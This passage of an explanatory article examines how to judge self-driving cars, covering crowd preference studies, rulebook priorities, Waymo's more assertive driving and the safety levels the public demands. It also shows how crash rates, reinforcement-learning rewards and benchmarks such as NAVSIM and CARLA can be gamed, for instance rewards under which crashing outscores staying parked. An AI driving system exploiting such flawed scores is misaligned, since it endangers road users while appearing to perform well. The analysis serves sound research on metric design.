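People sometimes agreed strongly about fairly subtle things. All 14 people who saw one pair preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road over one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In another pair, 33 of 34 preferred a car that passed close to pedestrians at low speed over one that left them more room but went much faster. But people split 13 to 7 on a pair with pedestrians on a crosswalk.

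These percentages depend on which pairs the researchers chose, and the researchers deliberately mixed easy comparisons with hard ones. Many of the drives were bad, with the car breaking an average of four of the researchers' 14 driving rules. Two competent self-driving cars would usually drive more alike, so people might find it harder to agree on which was better. The simulations had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and speed and comfort are difficult to judge from a video.

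Helou and colleagues also tested whether their 14 rules could reproduce the crowd's choices. The rules included not hitting people or vehicles, leaving enough room, not speeding and staying in lane. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, matched the crowd on 82.3% of pairs. Logistic regression, which weights each rule's violations and adds them up, matched it on 79.1%. Experts had also ranked the rules without seeing any of the choices. Their ranking left 118 pairs undecided, but with a small decision tree to decide those, it matched the crowd on 78.4%.

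The random forest was right on 93% of the pairs people agreed about most, but only 61% of the pairs they disagreed about most. Guessing would be right half the time. A short list of rules therefore seems to capture most of what people agree on.

But a model with a good average can still make terrible mistakes. In one pair the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 people thought it more reasonable to hit the vehicle. Both the random forest and the logistic regression ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable.

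### Why people disagree

Some disagreements come from a gap between the law and common practice. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through some all-way stops. Many people do the same when nobody is around, and a passenger might find a full stop fussy. Drivership would judge the car by what drivers ought to do rather than what they usually do, but that doesn't settle the matter if people think a slow roll through an empty intersection is fine. A regulator can still enforce the law, as one did with Tesla, or legislators can change it.

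Other disagreements arise because the car can't obey every rule at once. Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and can pass with enough room only by crossing the line. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) discussed a case like this with 18 experts on automated vehicles. In their version, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has to get to an important meeting.

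The experts consistently put safety first, and they were flexible about the law when following it strictly would defeat a more important purpose. Their views on efficiency, comfort and what the public would accept varied more. The study can't show how common each view is, because it was designed to collect reasons and the researchers found some of the experts through their professional networks.

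People can also disagree about whose interests should come first. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crosswalk before the pedestrian had finished crossing. The passenger and the driver behind might save a second or two, but the pedestrian may feel hurried or threatened. Passengers and pedestrians surveyed about the same car could therefore rate its driving differently.

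Some disagreements are a matter of taste. *DriveJudge* (2026), a paper about using AI models to evaluate driving, gives an example in which one car moves forward slowly and another stays still, and both are safe. An earlier collection of human choices contained many pairs like this, and *DriveJudge* removes them because forcing people to choose adds noise. Removing them makes sense when the choices will be used to train a score, but it also makes people seem to agree more than they do.

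### Putting the cyclist into a rulebook

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to write down which rules matter more than others. They developed it for their company nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

Each rule gives a possible drive a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and rises with the seriousness of the violation. A rulebook ranks some rules above others but may not rank every pair. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more seriously than B does, B breaks a higher-ranking rule more seriously than A does. If neither drive is at least as good as the other, the rulebook doesn't determine which to choose.

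Suppose that passing the cyclist within the lane would leave a gap of 0.8 metres, and that the rule asks for 1.5 metres. The car has three options, with these invented violation scores:

| Option | Collision | Gap too small by | Distance over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | None | 0 | 0 | 60 seconds |
| Squeeze past within the lane | None | 0.7 metres | 0 | 0 |
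| Cross the line to pass | None | 0 | 0.7 metres | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks highest, but it doesn't help the car choose here if the car can see far enough ahead to be sure nobody is coming. (If it can't, crossing the line might cause a head-on crash.) Suppose leaving the cyclist enough room ranks next, and staying behind the solid line and avoiding delay both rank below that, with neither ranked above the other.

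Waiting then ranks above squeezing past, even though waiting causes more delay, because squeezing past breaks the higher-ranking rule about the gap. Crossing the line ranks above squeezing past for the same reason. The rulebook doesn't rank waiting against crossing the line, because waiting causes more delay but keeps to the rule about the line, and the two are equal on the higher-ranking rules.

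People who agree that the cyclist's safety comes first can rule out squeezing past. They only have to argue about whether not crossing a solid line matters more than avoiding a minute's delay. If it does, the car waits, and otherwise it crosses the line.

Censi and colleagues tested a similar case with a stationary vehicle instead of a cyclist. Waiting wouldn't have helped, so they ranked getting past the vehicle above both leaving room and staying in lane. When they ranked leaving room above staying in lane, the car crossed the lane boundary. When they swapped those two, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

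A strict ranking doesn't let a large breach of one rule outweigh a tiny breach of a higher one. If avoiding delay ranks above not crossing the line, the car will cross the line to save one second, and with the opposite ranking it will follow the cyclist for an hour. Developers could count only delays of more than 30 seconds, although somebody would still have to choose that threshold. The car would then stay behind a cyclist who was about to turn off but overtake one who wasn't.

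The crowd's choices show the same problem. The experts' ranking put driving on the correct side of the road above leaving room for other vehicles, so it favoured the dangerously close pass that all 14 people had rejected. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small enough breaches of higher-ranked rules.

The best ranking may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) applied a new rulebook to the crowd's choices. One fixed ranking matched 80.9% of them, compared with about 86% with the best ranking for each situation. The researchers seem to have tuned and tested each ranking on the same choices, with only about 18 pairs per situation, so some of the improvement may be noise.

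But one of their examples suggests that the situation matters. When several pedestrians came close to the car, changing lanes to give them more room was the better choice under the fixed ranking. Most people preferred the car to stay on course, and Chang and colleagues think this is because the pedestrians had caused the close encounter.

The wording of a rule can also matter. When the researchers counted a car as on the correct side of the road if its centre was on that side, the rulebook's choice changed for 69 pairs.

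A rulebook makes a disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it. A legal standard like "careful and competent" doesn't resolve it either, because it doesn't specify whether staying behind a solid line matters more than avoiding a delay. Censi and colleagues think that every priority is open to discussion except putting human safety first. They estimate that it would take about 200 rules to cover driving in Massachusetts or Singapore completely, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They want national regulations, written after a public debate, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, because they don't think engineers should make those choices.

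They also suggest that countries could share a basic rulebook and add local rules. Drivers in different places have different habits, such as the "Massachusetts left" that Censi and colleagues mention, in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. It's less clear how much people in different countries disagree about how drivers should behave. Suryana and colleagues cite the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that found significant cultural differences in people's ethical preferences for self-driving cars. But its questions were about whom a car should save when a fatal crash is unavoidable, and people who disagree about that might still agree about how to overtake a cyclist. The Reasonable Crowd can't show how much countries disagree either, because all its participants had learned the habits of North American roads.

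### How people want to be driven

Developers could avoid some arguments about taste by letting each car copy its owner's driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people would like that. Fifteen students drove in a simulator and came back later as passengers. They experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own, without knowing that one was theirs.

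Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four driving tasks, so a car that copied each person's driving would have disappointed many of them. Overall, they preferred more defensive driving than their own. Yet on each task, at least 80% preferred the style that they believed was most like theirs, and 46% to 67% failed to identify their own.

Their preferences also depended on the task. The difference between people's own style and the one they preferred was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On a lane-changing task, several participants drove more cautiously than the "defensive" car, and one of them complained that a replay of their own driving left too much room. The study is weak evidence about the wider public, because it had only 15 participants, nearly all under 25, and used a simulator that didn't move. But it shows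 that asking people how they drive isn't a reliable way to find out how they want to be driven.

In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people rated their comfort continuously during calm and dynamic automated driving. A pedestrian made no significant difference to their comfort when the car drove calmly, but caused the greatest discomfort in the study when it drove dynamically. Some participants also trusted the calm car more after it had braked in good time for the pedestrian. So a passenger's preference for gentle driving can depend on whether the car seems to be putting someone else at risk, as well as on taste.

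### Waymo's more assertive cars

By late 2025 Waymo had changed how its cars drove, and people disagreed about whether this was an improvement. The cars had been very cautious for years. Passengers and other road users had complained that they stood for minutes behind badly parked vehicles or hesitated too long before merging, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025).

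The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes the new behaviour, including the illegal U-turn for which police stopped a Waymo in San Bruno and reports of rolling stops. MotorBiscuit repeats the account of a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, who "was taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated through a crosswalk as soon as he was out of its way. A regular passenger quoted in Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* said the cars now passed double-parked vehicles closely enough that she sometimes noticed.

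According to EVMagz, Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told reporters that the cars needed to be assertive so that they didn't disrupt traffic. He said they still had to follow traffic laws but should also use "common sense". Wilkins, writing for Futurism, called the change "bizarre" and thought it undermined the safety record that had been Waymo's main selling point.

They could both be partly right, because "more assertive" describes several changes. Merging without a long hesitation helps the passenger and the drivers behind, and few people would object. Setting off the moment a pedestrian is clear helps the same people but may frighten the pedestrian. Rolling through a stop sign breaks the law. Somebody could welcome the quicker merging and still want Waymo to stop the rest. Asking whether the cars now drive "better" therefore probably makes people seem more divided than they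 would be about each change.

WDEF reports that Waymo also says assertive cars blend in and are more predictable. That seems plausible for someone who expects a car to drive like a human. But Schreiber was surprised because he had got used to the old, timid Waymos.

Most of this evidence is anecdotes that other outlets took from the Journal's article, which can't show how often the cars do these things. Waymo's published crash totals include driving from before and after the change, so they can't show whether it made the cars more or less safe. Even if the change had no effect on crashes, a pedestrian could reasonably object to a car that seemed impatient.

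### How safe people want the cars to be

People can agree that a car should avoid crashes and still disagree about what crash rate is acceptable. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three US surveys on this question, with 4,566 participants in total.

In the first survey, 1,745 people said how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would use it. Some considered a self-driving car and the others a car with a human driver. Only 11% were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the threshold that did best in RAND's models.

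One reason is that people have a high opinion of their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves more highly also demanded more from a self-driving car. That would be sensible if their ratings were accurate, because a very safe driver could increase their risk by switching to a car only slightly safer than average.

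They can't all be right, but the first survey didn't prove this. A few terrible drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most people are safer than average. The survey also gave people no way to say they were worse than average. The second survey asked 896 people to rank themselves among US drivers, which avoided both problems. The median answer was the 76th percentile, although only half of all drivers can be in the top half.

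In the third survey, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves, to make their self-ratings more realistic. This lowered their average estimate of their own rank from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less from human drivers, but what they demanded from self-driving cars did not clearly change. Across the whole survey, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

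Shariff and colleagues attribute this gap to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software even when it performs as well as a person. They also think that promises of safety can backfire, because people react especially badly when something that should protect them causes harm. In one experiment they cite, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. People may react the same way when a self-driving car advertised as safer than a human driver hits someone.

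The surveys were about hypothetical cars, and the third took place in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. People may answer differently now that many have ridden in a Waymo. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be enough for someone who demanded a car 75% safer than the average driver, but not for someone who demanded 90%.

### How far agreement explains the popularity of crash counts

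The evidence only partly supports the idea that people agree about the worst driving and disagree about style. Such a pattern would explain why crashes became the usual measure.

People disagree about small differences in style, such as whether to creep forward or stay still, but they agree about a good deal of bad driving that causes no crash. About 14% of the pairs in The Reasonable Crowd, roughly 235, included a collision. Even if all of these were among the 763 pairs on which more than 90% of people agreed, more than two-thirds of the 763 would involve no collision.

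People sometimes disagreed even when there was a collision. Of the 34 people who compared a drive that hit a vehicle with one that hit a pedestrian, five preferred the one that hit the pedestrian, though some may not have realised what had happened, because the videos didn't always show collisions clearly. But all 14 people agreed about the car that strayed slightly over the centre of the road. People seem to agree when one drive is much worse than the other, whether or not anybody crashes, and to disagree when the two are similar or are bad in different ways.

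Crash counts have other advantages that probably matter as much. Crashes leave records, whereas Austin could count the times Waymo's cars illegally passed its school buses only because the buses had cameras. Numbers are also useful for reassuring people. *How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021), which draws on 50 interviews with people who develop or study self-driving cars, contrasts two approaches to safety. The "safety-in-numbers" approach treats safety as self-evident and uses figures to reassure the public, while the "safety-by-design" approach starts from the difficulty of establishing safety at all.

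A regulator could therefore measure more than crashes without settling every argument about good driving. Few people would object to penalising a car that speeds past pedestrians, squeezes past cyclists or illegally passes a stopped school bus. A precise score for how quickly a car merges or how gently it brakes would be harder to justify, so a regulator could set wide limits for these and leave the rest to companies and their passengers.

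## What happens when a score becomes the goal

Companies will try to do well on whatever a regulator measures, and driving better isn't always the cheapest way to do that. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A company looks better in California's disengagement reports if its test drivers are slow to take over. *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety*, a 2018 article whose writer had taken Google's course for test drivers, argues that this gives companies a reason to discourage caution.

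### Lowering a crash rate without driving better

A crash rate can fall because a fleet has added easy miles. Take the earlier example, in which human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown, twice in the suburbs and 3 times on average. A fleet that crashes half as often as people in both places drives 10 million miles downtown and has 30 crashes. It then adds 10 million suburban miles and has 10 more:

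before: 30 ÷ 10 = 3 crashes per million miles

after: (30 + 10) ÷ (10 + 10) = 2 crashes per million miles

The fleet's accident rate has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2, with the same software. Compared with the city average of 3, the fleet seems to have gone from no safer than human drivers to 33% safer. Waymo's reweighting of the human benchmark corrects for this. The reweighted benchmark also falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the fleet is 50% safer than human drivers both before and after.

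Driving without passengers also lowers the injury rate, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. A fleet that always carries passengers might have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles, 30 of which hurt only people in its own cars. If it drove half those miles empty, about 15 of those 30 crashes would hurt nobody, and the rate would fall from 1.00 to 0.85 per million miles. But the fleet would carry passengers for only 50 million miles, so its injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles would rise from 1.0 to 1.7.

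A company can also lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult streets. Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles, and 5 of them happen on a few difficult streets that make up 5% of its driving. If the cars take detours twice as long, they replace 0.5 million difficult miles with 1 million ordinary ones, where they have about 1.6 crashes instead of 5. The fleet now has 16.6 crashes in 10.5 million miles, and its rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The cars drive no better than before, though the policy may still be sensible because fewer people get hurt.

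Finally, a fleet can lower its crash rate by having its cars stop whenever the software is uncertain. Suppose the same fleet's cars hit something in 8 of the 20 crashes, and other road users hit them in the other 12. Stopping more often prevents 6 of the 8 but leads to 3 more rear-end crashes, so the rate falls from 2.0 to 1.7 crashes per million miles. If each car stops for 30 seconds every 50 miles, the fleet makes 200,000 stops and its passengers wait for about 1,700 hours, which the crash rate doesn't include.

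The two main comparisons of Waymo with human drivers correct for only some of this.

| Change | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adding easy miles | Corrects for location but not time of day | Gives separate results by city but doesn't correct within a city |
| Driving empty | Doesn't correct the injury rate, but also counts airbag crashes | Doesn't correct the injury rate, but also counts crashes with only property damage |
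| Avoiding hard streets | Corrects only if the detour is in a different map cell | Doesn't correct |
| Stopping when in doubt | Counts cars that hit the stopped Waymo, but not the delay | Counts cars that hit the stopped Waymo, but not the delay |

A company can lower its crash rate without intending to. If it expands into the suburbs because customers live there, the rate will fall.

### Rewards that make crashing worthwhile

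Developers also use scores to train driving software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different ways of driving, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn more points. A formula called the reward function determines the points. If the formula is wrong, the program can learn to drive badly.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 research papers that used this method, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the top four in the table means the function has a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

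| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Does it give points for a way of driving, rather than for results? | Yes, in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it give the better of two trips the higher score? | No, in 7 of the 9 functions they could test |
| How much crash risk does it allow? | All 9 allowed more than a drunk teenager's |
| Can bad habits earn points? | A racing program learned to stay in the middle of the track, which kept it from taking the best line |
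| Does it leave out something important? | Without passenger comfort, a car may learn to drive jerkily |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs overlap |
| Did the designers adjust it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Does the paper describe the whole task? | Only 1 of 10 did |

Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space, to check whether the better trip scores higher. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine scoring functions gave the crash more points. One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave a point for every metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. Knox and colleagues calculated that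 a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre trip would score about 501 under this function, while a parked car would score 0.

The other two functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how many successful trips would make up for one crash. One of the two, by Isele and others, was for crossing or turning at a junction. It gave 1 point for getting through, took away 10 for a crash, and took away 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. Knox and colleagues assumed a turn about 20 metres long that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds:

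- success: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1
- staying still until time runs out: −(100 × 0.01) = −1

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and staying still are worth the same when:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 0.835

That is about 5.06 successful turns for each crash. Adding the half turn before the crash gives the distance:

(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km

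Under this function, a car that crashed every 110 metres would score the same as one that stayed parked, and a car that crashed every 200 metres would score higher. The strictest of the nine functions set the limit at one crash per 1.02 km, which Knox and colleagues estimate is still about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

In the IIHS data, human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 396,000 km. For the junction function to be as strict as average human driving, its penalty for a crash would have to be about 36 million points instead of 10. Junctions are more dangerous than most roads, so a fair penalty would be smaller, but probably still in the millions.

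Researchers penalize crashes lightly because a program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the program improves.

These were research projects, mostly in simulators, and one was a racing game, so the results don't show that any robotaxi learned from such a reward function. Most of the papers that gave points for a way of driving also judged the finished program by other measures. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can realistically check by hand whether a reward function encourages bad behaviour in something as complex as driving, and calls for automatic checks.

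### Combining safety, progress and comfort

Researchers who compare driving programs usually want one number that covers more than crashes. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, does this with recordings of real traffic. A planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along it while the other vehicles do what they did in the recording. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for the original score:

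score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) ÷ 12

*MORE* (2026) defines the parts:

- NC (no at-fault collisions) is 1 if the car causes no collision. The penalty is softer for hitting a stationary object.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above a set limit.
- C (comfort) is 1 if the car doesn't accelerate or brake too sharply or abruptly.
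- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely manage.

The score for each scene is a weighted average of the other three metrics, multiplied by NC and DAC. A planner that causes a collision with another vehicle or leaves the road therefore scores zero for that scene, but it can make up for a poor result on one of the other three with a good result on another.

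Suppose two planners never cause a collision or leave the road. One is cautious and never gets too close to anyone, but makes only 60% of the possible progress. The other is brisk and makes 95%, but gets too close in 30% of scenes. Both are comfortable:

cautious: (5 × 1.00 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 0.60) ÷ 12 = 0.83

brisk: (5 × 0.70 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 0.95) ÷ 12 = 0.85

The brisk planner wins. If the weight on progress were 3 instead of 5, the weights would add up to 10 and the cautious planner would win:

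cautious: (5 × 1.00 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.60) ÷ 10 = 0.88

brisk: (5 × 0.70 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.95) ÷ 10 = 0.84

The driving is the same. The choice between a weight of 5 and 3 for progress depends on how much delay to accept for a safer gap, and people could reasonably disagree.

Even with the multiplication, a rare collision barely lowers a planner's average score. If the brisk planner also caused a collision in one scene out of 100, it would score zero in that scene, but its average would fall by less than 0.01. With the original weights, it would still score higher than the cautious planner, which never caused a collision.

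The second version of NAVSIM covers more traffic rules by adding penalty multipliers for driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. Its weighted average includes lane keeping and two measures of comfort. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), progress and time to collision keep their weights of 5, while the other three measures each have a weight of 2.

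This version also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. The exception is useful when, for instance, a parked truck forces every driver over the line, but it can excuse bad driving because the human driver drove badly in the same place. Researchers have had to correct how the exception works, and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction separately.

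### High scores and poor driving

NAVSIM is an open-loop test, in which the planner's choices don't affect what the other vehicles do. In a closed-loop test, the car drives a whole route, other vehicles react to it, and a small mistake can lead to a larger one. Wang and colleagues at Bosch compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator.

An older open-loop measure, the distance between a planned path and the one a human driver took, proved nearly useless. The planner with the smallest error of the seven had the second-worst closed-loop score.

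NAVSIM did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two tests across eight planners. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the planners in the same order. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found a strong correlation between NAVSIM's second version and closed-loop scores in a different simulator.

A planner called SafeDrive came third in NAVSIM but only fifth in the closed-loop test, even though it scored best of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Wang and colleagues think it was too cautious, because Bench2Drive can reduce a score by 30% each time a car drives too slowly. Their own paper doesn't support this explanation very well. It says that the version of the test they used reports slow driving separately from the score. Also, two of the planners that overtook SafeDrive, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt,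 had made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM. Luck may account for some of the difference, since one planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive was 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

Closed-loop scores can have loopholes of their own. CARLA's main score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. On a 10 km route, a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre would score:

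- 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 if it stops after 1 km
- 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stops after 2 km
- 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 if it finishes

The car scores twelve times as much for stopping after 2 km as for finishing. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) identified this incentive and proposed a formula that gave much lower scores to cars that stopped after 1 km. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of CARLA's public leaderboard has since changed the penalty to encourage cars to finish. The old formula still matters on long routes, where the official score can fall as a car completes more of the route, so *PlanT 2.0* (2025) used an adjusted score for those routes.

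All these results come from simulators, so they are weak evidence about what happens on real roads. The closest real case is probably Waymo's school-bus fault, where a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses led the cars to pass them illegally. As in the simulator results, one aim overrode a more important one, though Waymo wasn't trying to raise a published score.

### Learning a score from people

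A fixed formula can also penalise good driving. If a car swerves partly off the road to avoid an emergency, NAVSIM gives it zero, though a good driver might do the same. Waymo has tried to solve this by asking people to rate the driving.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each recording, trained raters find the moment when the driver has to make a decision. A model produces up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows these down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters choose three paths, including at least one good one, and score each out of 10.

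Every path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency. Raters can take off more when a path has several faults. A path with one safety fault therefore scores 8, the same as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. Many people would consider the safety fault much worse.

The rater feedback score then measures how closely a planner's path matches one of the three. At 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, a planner gets a path's full rating if it is within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, and within 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. The limits are tighter at lower speeds. Outside them, the score drops quickly:

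score = rating × 0.1^(error ÷ limit − 1)

The formula uses whichever error is larger relative to its limit. Suppose a planner follows a path rated 10 but goes too fast, so that it is 6 metres too far ahead after 3 seconds and 9 metres after 5 seconds:

- after 3 seconds: 10 × 0.1^(6 ÷ 4 − 1) = 3.2
- after 5 seconds: 10 × 0.1^(9 ÷ 7.2 − 1) = 5.6

If neither of the other two paths gives a better match, the planner's score is the average, 4.4.

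No planner can score below 4, however badly it drives. Xu and colleagues show a planner that scored 4 after turning right when all three rated paths turned left. Driving into a wall could also score 4, and so could a safe manoeuvre that the raters hadn't included. The score measures how closely a planner follows paths that people liked, but not how dangerous its other choices are.

Disagreement between raters can change the score without being visible in it. If one rater gives 10 to waiting behind a cyclist and 7 to overtaking, and another does the reverse, a planner that overtakes scores 7 or 10 depending on whose ratings the dataset contains, because the formula has room for only one rating per path. Averaging would give both paths 8.5, as if the raters agreed that each had a small fault. The Reasonable Crowd, by contrast, recorded how people's votes were split. Waymo's method does allow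 a rater to judge two paths equally good, because both can get a 10.

Developers have already started training planners on the rater feedback score. A planner called Poutine used it as the reward and scored 7.99. A similar planner, AutoVLA, learned to stay close to the human driver's path instead and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues think Poutine gained more from this training because its reward matched the test. The two planners also learned from different data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, we can't tell from the score whether Poutine became a better driver or only learned what Waymo's raters like.

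To check the score, Xu and colleagues made changes that should improve a planner, such as giving it more camera views. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. The rise is reassuring, but it doesn't show that planners with higher scores would crash less.

The overall score can also hide a weakness, because it is an average over eleven kinds of situation, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The planner in *NoRD* (2026) averaged 7.71 but scored 6.53 on "Spotlight" scenes, which are especially challenging. Scoring one point lower on those scenes would have reduced its average by only 0.09.

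### The defence of simple targets

These problems make a plain crash rate look like a better measure. A company whose cars injure more people per mile than human drivers do can't offset that with smooth braking if it is judged by crash rate alone. With a composite score, the company could argue that the weights are wrong, and it may have a point, since changing one weight was enough to reverse the ranking of the two planners above.

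Knox and colleagues support part of this argument. They quote the standard advice in artificial intelligence to reward the results you want rather than the behaviour you think will produce them. Rewarding a car for staying in the middle of the lane, for example, discourages it from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Counting injuries avoids this problem because an injury is a result.

A simpler formula can also be just as informative. Wang and colleagues multiplied NAVSIM's results for collisions, staying on the road and progress, and left out comfort and time to collision. This version has no weights, and its correlation with the closed-loop ranking was also 0.90. But the eight planners differed little in comfort or time to collision, so the simpler formula may be less informative for planners that differ more. Wang and colleagues also want benchmarks to publish the separate results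 along with the total, so that readers don't have to accept the benchmark's weights.

But a target can be too simple. Miles per collision covers only distance and a count of bad events, two of the eight things Knox and colleagues think a driving score should include. RAND rated crash measures as hard to manipulate. That is true of the crashes themselves, but a company can still choose which miles its cars drive.

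Another option is to convert everything into money. *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety* suggests a cost per mile, which for human drivers would be about 6 cents, the average price of insurance. Knox and colleagues suggest something similar and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. In the example of the fleet that stops when in doubt, 1,700 hours of waiting prevented three crashes. At $20 an hour, that is about $11,000 per crash prevented, not counting the time of drivers stuck behind. That may well be worth paying to prevent serious crashes, but not scraped bumpers. Someone still has to choose the prices, but other people can see them and object.

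Crash counts also have an advantage over any fixed test, because public roads keep producing situations that nobody has prepared for. An agency could invent new situations in a simulator and score every company's cars on them, but the 2018 article warns that this would work only once, since developers would then design their cars to pass.
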